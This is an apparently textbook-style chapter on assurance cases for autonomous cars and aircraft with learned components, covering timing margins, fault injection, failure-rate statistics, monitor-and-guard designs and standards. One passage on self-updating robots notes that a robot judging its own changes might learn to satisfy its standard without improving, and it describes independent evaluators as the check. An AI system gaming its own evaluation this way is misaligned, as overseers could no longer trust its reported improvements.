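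*Detecting earlier* can mean using a faster camera or requiring fewer confirming images, though requiring fewer images will cause more false alarms, as the previous section showed. It can also mean making better use of data the system already has. In Tempe, keeping the record of the woman's movement might have saved several seconds, far more than any faster processor could. Uber made that change after the crash.

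*Simplifying the response* leaves less to do after a detection. A fixed manoeuvre such as full braking needs no search for another path. Engineers can also divide the response into a harmless first step and a forceful second one. If the car starts building brake pressure at the first detection, the 200 milliseconds of build-up overlap with the 200 milliseconds of confirmation. A false alarm then has almost no effect, because the car releases the pressure before it slows noticeably. For this car, dividing the response is probably the best option, since it keeps both the speed and the confirmation.

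If none of this is enough, engineers have to *narrow the operating conditions*, for example by excluding wet roads or streets where parked vehicles hide the view. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared, the original car needs 19.2 metres to stop. It would have to slow to 8.6 metres per second to stop within 15 metres.

Engineers have to repeat the calculation after every change to the system. Starting the brakes early leaves this car only 0.3 metres to spare, enough to absorb 30 milliseconds of extra delay. If a more accurate network takes 150 milliseconds per image instead of 100, the car needs 15.2 metres and again cannot stop in time.

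## Building and testing the assurance case

A car can pass the timing test and still be unsafe, because the test assumes that the monitor will detect the obstacle, that the brakes will deliver the expected force, and that somebody has identified the right hazards. An assurance case combines these separate results into one argument that the system is acceptably safe in stated operating conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim they support must be true too. This can require more evidence than a merely plausible argument, but it exposes unsupported claims.

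### The chain of claims

The car in the timing example travels at 10 metres per second and needs 16.7 metres to stop, including 6.7 metres for delays. The top claim in its case is that it does not hit stationary obstacles at that speed on dry roads. Five claims support it (all figures are illustrative):

| Claim | For this car | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The envelope covers the hazards | Avoiding contact prevents the harm in question | Hazard analysis; incident records from similar cars | An accident or citation while every margin was positive |
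| The monitors detect departures | A monitor confirms any obstacle within 0.45 s of its coming into view | Tests on continuous recordings; fault injection | An obstacle confirmed late or never |
| The countermeasure works from where it starts | Full braking stops the car within 10 m | Proof for the braking formula; track tests | A longer stop on a permitted road |
| It acts in time | Full braking begins within 0.22 s of confirmation | Timing analysis; measurements under heavy computing load | A longer delay |
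| The assumptions hold | Obstacles come into view at least 16.7 m away; the road is dry | Surveys of the route; checks during operation | A parked van that hides an obstacle until 15 m |

The argument is deductive because the 0.45 and 0.22 seconds in the table add up to the total delay that the stopping distance allows for. A test report showing only that the monitor detected obstacles before the car reached them would not support the claim, because a detection at 8 metres would count as a success even though the car would crash.

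No assessor will be certain of any of these five claims. An assessor who is 99% confident in each can be at least 95% confident that all five are true, because the doubts add up to at most 5%. This holds even if the doubts share a cause.

Some of the evidence comes from suppliers. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes modular cases, in which a manufacturer builds its case on those of its suppliers. The manufacturer must account for the suppliers' assumptions as well as their claims. If the brake supplier's deceleration figure of 5 metres per second squared assumes new tyres, the manufacturer must either ensure the tyres are new or use a lower figure.

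### Fault injection

Dangerous departures from required behaviour are rare in ordinary testing, so engineers create them. In *fault injection*, they introduce a fault into the running system and record whether the monitor reports it, how long the response takes, and what state the system ends up in. Jäger and colleagues did this by reversing their robot's steering, and Collins Aerospace did it by running badly trained networks. Such tests are already expected for conventional aviation software. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions engineers evaluate.

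A plan for the car might include these faults:

| Injected fault | Claim it tests | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the obstacle from the network's output | Detection | A radar monitor confirms the obstacle within 0.45 s |
| Delay the monitor's messages by 50, 100 and 200 ms | Timing | The car notices the delay and slows down |
| Limit the brakes to 4 m/s² | Assumptions | The car measures the loss and lowers its top speed |
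| Stop the monitor's program | The monitor itself | The decision module treats silence as an alarm |
| Report an obstacle that does not exist | Needless interventions | The car cancels the response before it slows noticeably |

Engineers should vary the size of each injected fault, because large faults are often the easiest to detect. A camera that goes black will trigger almost any monitor, but a steady heading error of 3 degrees may not. Engineers should also inject faults when the system is near the edge of its recoverable region, because a fault on an empty road shows little about whether the countermeasure starts soon enough.

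The monitor needs its own tests because a failed monitor raises no alarms, just like a working monitor that has detected no problem. Suppose a monitor fails silently once in 10,000 hours on average, and engineers test it every 100 hours. A failure then goes unnoticed for 50 hours on average, so the monitor is not working 0.5% of the time. Testing it every 10 hours, for instance by showing a car's monitor a recorded obstacle whenever the car starts, cuts this to 0.05%.

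If the system handles 300 injected faults out of 300, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it handles at least 99% of such faults. The claim applies only to faults like the ones they injected. The test also doesn't measure how often faults occur, since the engineers chose when to cause them.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A proof about a braking formula applies to a car only if the formula's assumptions are true of that car. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance to find out which assumptions researchers state. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled each assumption with one or more types.

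More than half the labels (53.8%) concerned the mathematical model, for example how it simplified the system or how closely it matched reality. Only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Safety guarantees were the most common kind, yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind them than of those behind performance guarantees. Papers also rarely stated assumptions about neural networks. They usually treated a network as one more mathematical function, so if a guarantee failed, a reader could not tell whether the network had caused the failure.

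Many safety guarantees, such as the contracts for the taxiing aircraft, apply only from particular starting states, so engineers should check that a guarantee covers every state in which their system may start.

The percentages describe published papers, and deployed systems may be better documented. The researchers labelled the assumptions by hand and acknowledge that their broad modelling category may include some assumptions about sensors. They also note that page limits may explain some omissions. Even so, an engineer who uses a guarantee from this literature will often have to work out its sensing assumptions.

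Li and colleagues recommend stating limits on sensor noise, missing data and delay, together with the minimum detection rate for critical objects. They also recommend testing how the guarantee changes when an assumption weakens. Each missing camera image delays detection by 0.1 seconds and adds 1 metre to the distance the car needs.

For guarantees that involve chance, they recommend separating two sources of uncertainty:

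Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

D stands for the collection of the data and Ω for what happens in each run. With α at 1% and δ at 5%, at least 95% of the data sets that engineers might have collected would give a system that keeps its guarantee in at least 99% of runs. A claim of "95% safe" is ambiguous because the percentage could refer to data sets or to runs.

### A register of assumptions

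Engineers can keep the assumptions in a register that links each one to the claims that depend on it, a check and a response. Part of the car's register might read:

| Assumption | What depends on it | Check during operation | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | 10 m braking distance | Compare commanded and measured braking; detect wheel slip | Recalculate with the lower figure and slow down |
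| Ten images arrive every second | Detection within 0.45 s | Check timestamps | Slow down; stop if images cease |
| The view ahead is at least 16.7 m | Time budget | Measure the visible clear distance | Slow down until the car can stop within its view |
| Obstacles resemble those in the tests | Detection rate | Novelty monitor, as a partial check | Slow down; add the new cases to the tests |
| Camera and radar do not miss the same obstacle | Bound on missed obstacles | None during a run | Review recordings and incidents; raise the estimate of shared failures |

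A check may come too late or test too little. A gentle stop at 2 metres per second squared does not show that the car can brake at 5, and a shortfall may show up only when the car brakes hard for an obstacle. The register should therefore also record how early each check can reveal a problem, and assumptions with late checks need a larger margin from the start.

Zheng and colleagues propose that a component report "unknown" or a degraded status when one of its assumptions fails, so that the rest of the system does not treat its output as fact. They also recommend versioned contracts that change with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. Version numbers let an assessor see which evidence applies to the software now running.

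Assumptions that are not checked during operation deserve the most attention. One of these in the car's register is that the camera and radar fail separately, and the arithmetic below shows how much depends on it.

### What failure-free testing can support

If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in n hours is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a failure-free test at 95% confidence, engineers set this probability to 5%:

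e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Showing that a system meets a target of 10⁻⁶ failures an hour takes three million hours without a failure, or nearly three and a half years of continuous driving by 100 cars. If one failure occurs, the test must run for about 4.7 million hours. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same and that the test conditions match those in service.

Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ an hour is a thousand times stricter. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain the figure in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour for each condition gives about one such event in the life of the fleet.

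For a system that acts only on certain occasions, engineers count *demands*, such as obstacles that require braking, instead of hours. To support a failure probability of p per demand, they need about 3/p demands without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible down to a p of about 10⁻⁴, which requires about 30,000 demands, provided that test cases occur as often as in real use and that the test correctly judges each result.

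### Combining a learned component with a simple guard

Testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, so engineers are tempted to calculate them by multiplying the failure rates of separate components. This is correct only if the components fail independently. For example, if a learned controller fails to brake for one obstacle in 1,000, and a separate monitor independently misses one in 1,000, both fail for one obstacle in a million.

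Suppose instead that 1% of obstacles appear against a low sun, that each system misses 10% of those, and that neither misses any others. Each system still fails once in 1,000. The probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million that independence would give. In general, the joint probability is the product of the two systems' average failure probabilities plus the covariance of their failure probabilities across demands. The covariance is positive when both are more likely to fail in the same situations. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separately developed programs failed together more often than independence would predict.

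Their own method replaces one of the two failure probabilities with the probability that the simpler system contains any relevant fault. The idea came from the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, in which either of two systems could shut down the reactor. The main system's software had about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim that it was free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so making that claim about it was at least conceivable.

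Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. Call B *perfect* if it will never fail to act when it should, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The pair fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. As a worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed property of its design. Given p_A and p_B, A's failure on one demand reveals nothing about it, so multiplication is valid.

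The probability that both channels fail on a demand is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

In practice, assessors have to estimate both numbers, and their doubts may be linked. For example, a failure of A in testing may suggest that the developers misunderstood a requirement that B shares. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for such common causes and assume that both channels fail whenever one is present. The bound becomes approximately

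C + p_A × p_B

With their example values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Improving both channels can at most halve this, because C remains. Shared sensors and misunderstood requirements are therefore worth as much attention as the channels.

An alternative from Littlewood and Povyakalo does not assume that the assessors' beliefs are independent. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor can multiply the two bounds and add the two doubts (5% and 10%) to be 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend this work to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is so small that it makes no practical difference.

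The bound suits a guard that applies a short, proved braking formula to radar measurements. For a monitor known to detect only 95% of errors, the bound is no better than p_A alone, because the monitor is certainly imperfect and p_B is therefore 1. Such a monitor may still help a great deal, but engineers have to show this by measuring how often the monitor and the network fail on the same demands. Supporting a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 demands without a joint failure.

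### Needless interventions need their own claim

A guard that brakes constantly would never miss an obstacle. The bound above covers only failures to act, so Littlewood and Rushby analyse unnecessary actions separately. In simplified form, the total risk per hour is at most

c₁ × d × (C + p_A × p_B) + c₂ × f

where d is the number of demands per hour, f the number of needless interventions per hour, and c₁ and c₂ the harm done by a missed demand and a needless intervention. The rarity of demands reduces the first term but not the second, because a guard can act needlessly at any moment.

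Suppose the car meets an obstacle that requires emergency braking once in 100 hours. With the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the risk from missed obstacles is 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions an hour. If the guard also brakes needlessly once in 100 hours, and one such stop in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, the risk from needless braking is 10⁻⁵ collisions an hour, fifty times as high (illustrative figures). A proof that the guard always brakes when it should would not reduce that risk.

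Suppressing alarms can be dangerous. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever appeared healthier, but that computer could not transmit its commands. An independent component monitored fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false warnings. The assurance case for such a warning system needs one claim about missed alarms and another about needless ones, each with its own evidence, and both claims should cover every rule that suppresses an alarm.

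### Guard the learned part or assure it?

The bound assumes that a simple guard exists. Whether one does is the central disagreement about assurance for learned components.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer to minimise trust in the learned part. They argue that engineers need a near-complete understanding of any critical component and that nobody can have this for machine learning. They propose defence in depth, with layers of simpler systems guarding the learned one, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured. In a 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they criticise the shift of attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

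The opposing view is that engineers must assure the learned part itself, because a guard needs information about the vehicle's surroundings. A proved braking rule cannot protect a pedestrian the vehicle fails to detect, and for some tasks, such as recognising a loading school bus, there is no simpler way to check the result. Agogino and colleagues list the evidence that this approach would require for aircraft. Developers would have to show that the requirements are correct, that the data are representative, complete and accurate, that the model handles new and disturbed inputs, and that it still performs as required after conversion into onboard software.

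Advocates of guards can reply that there is no established way to convert such evidence into a failure rate. Good data and careful training make failures less likely, but not by a known factor. The NASA report does not address how much evidence is sufficient for a given level of risk. Advocates of assuring the learned part can reply that a guard with learned perception is itself a learned component that needs assurance, and that a poor primary controller makes the guard intervene more often, with the risks already described.

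Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards need learned perception and that both approaches are necessary. They look for ways to reduce the demands on it, such as using diverse sensors and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-understood parts. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, they also suggest *predictive processing* as a possible way to build a trustworthy model of the surroundings. Such a system predicts what its sensors should report next and uses any mismatch with the actual readings to correct its model.

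The Littlewood–Rushby bound requires both testing and analysis, because p_A has to come from testing the learned channel and p_B from analysing the guard. For a hazard that an independent sensor can measure, such as a solid object within stopping distance, the argument should rest mainly on the guard. For a duty that depends on interpreting a scene, it has to rest on the learned channel, and the claim should be no stronger than the test data support.

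### What the standards ask for

The main standards divide in a similar way. ASTM F3269, which ASTM International published in 2017 and revised in 2021, takes the guard approach to aircraft. It describes how to limit the behaviour of a function too complex for conventional assurance, using a safety monitor, a switch and recovery functions that engineers can assure.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated on the learned component. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, with comments due by February 2026. The proposal, which does not bind manufacturers until the agency adopts it, covers evidence about data, training and the finished model, as well as the role of human operators.

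SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 is a joint industry project to define a development process for aeronautical products that contain machine learning, from requirements and data to the installed software. It was still a draft in 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration are still developing their guidance, and expects manufacturers to begin with narrow applications they can verify thoroughly.

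For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for AI components, manage the data, analyse possible errors, support their conclusions with an assurance argument and keep monitoring after release. It supplements ISO 26262 and, as a publicly available specification, has a lower status than a full international standard. None of these documents contains a checklist that guarantees approval, so manufacturers should agree early with the regulator which edition applies and what evidence it will accept.

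### Calculating confidence during operation

An assurance case written before deployment does not show whether its claims hold at a particular moment. For a camera-based taxiing system, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) calculates the probability that the aircraft is truly within 2 metres of the centreline, given everything the system has observed. The paper calls this probability an *assurance measure*.

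A dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another over time, computes this probability. It combines the current image, the neural network's estimates of position and heading, and a check for unusual images. It also predicts the probability over the next two seconds, about as long as an aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the system treats the claim as false. A separate component uses the probability to choose between continuing, slowing and stopping.

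The researchers took a neural network trained in clear weather and tested it in simulation under an overcast sky. When the aircraft was outside the limit, the network's own estimate showed this only 1% of the time, while the assurance measure did so 99% of the time. But the measure also gave false alarms in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was inside the limit.

The researchers were "cautiously optimistic" and said that their validation was not exhaustive. The measure is also complex, using 280 decision trees trained on about 37,000 examples to interpret images. Its threshold allows the aircraft to continue with up to a 30% chance of being outside the limit. The partner company's engineers helped choose that figure to balance safety against unnecessary stops, and an assessor should ask for evidence that it achieves this balance.

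### What to recheck after an update

An update can invalidate evidence about parts that nobody changed. Waymo's school-bus violations began this way, after a new prediction method triggered an existing feature for clearing the road. Engineers therefore have to trace which claims depend on the changed part:

| Changed part | Recheck | Evidence that usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | Size and duration of its errors; running time; monitors that use its data, activations or predictions; rate of needless interventions | Recoverable region; proof of the guard |
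| Monitor | Response to injected faults; needless interventions per hour; delay | Recoverable region; tests of the learned component alone |
| Backup controller | Recoverable region; alarm thresholds; time to take effect; rule for returning control | Tests of the learned component alone |
| Sensors or brakes | Every calculation that uses their accuracy, delay or force | Hazard list, if the task is unchanged |

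A simple guard reduces the testing needed to justify a retrained network. If the guard stays the same, so does p_B, and engineers need new evidence only for p_A. Supporting a p_A of 10⁻³ takes about 3,000 representative demands without a failure. Without the guard, supporting the same overall figure of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 150,000 such demands after every update. This reduction in testing is lost if the guard uses the retrained network's output.

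Repeated testing on the same cases gradually weakens the evidence, because developers adjust each version until it passes. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that update themselves. In its framework, the robot's verification stage decides which changes to keep, but it cannot judge changes to itself, since it might learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better. An independent evaluator judges those changes, using tasks and scoring rules that the robot's improvement process can't read, train on or alter. When the evaluator adds new tasks, it also retests earlier versions or compares all versions on a fixed subset. The same rules make sense when people retrain the component.

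### Learning from service

Once the system is in use, engineers can compare what happens with what the case predicted. If the case predicts one intervention in 100 hours, they should see about 10 in 1,000 hours. If that prediction were right, the chance of seeing 20 or more would be about 0.3%, so if they do see 20, either the learned component is worse than the tests suggested or the operating conditions have changed. A sudden absence of interventions also needs investigation, because the monitor may have stopped working.

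Near misses can also reveal problems before a collision occurs. If the car stops 3 metres from obstacles in its first month but 1 metre from them in its sixth, the brakes or the detector may be deteriorating. Engineers can then correct the register and lower the speed before a claim fails.

If the guard fails to act because of a design fault, developers can no longer claim that it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby say that if assurance testing reveals a fault in a channel, the entire channel must be replaced. The guard's failure may also show that the developers misunderstood a requirement, in which case they must also raise the estimate of C.

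Successful service can strengthen the case, but how much depends on what engineers knew beforehand. If they had no prior evidence and considered all failure rates equally plausible, n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n hours without one. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss *conservative Bayesian inference*, which combines service experience with earlier confidence in the design. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a guard has no dangerous fault. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another n hours without one is at least 97%, however often a faulty guard would fail.

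Manufacturers can use this result to expand in stages, with each failure-free period supporting a longer or larger deployment. During the first period they have only the original 90%, and other road users bear the remaining risk, so the first deployment should be small, slow and closely supervised. The calculation also depends on the component plausibly being free of dangerous faults, so it can strengthen the claim for a simple guard much more than for the network it guards.
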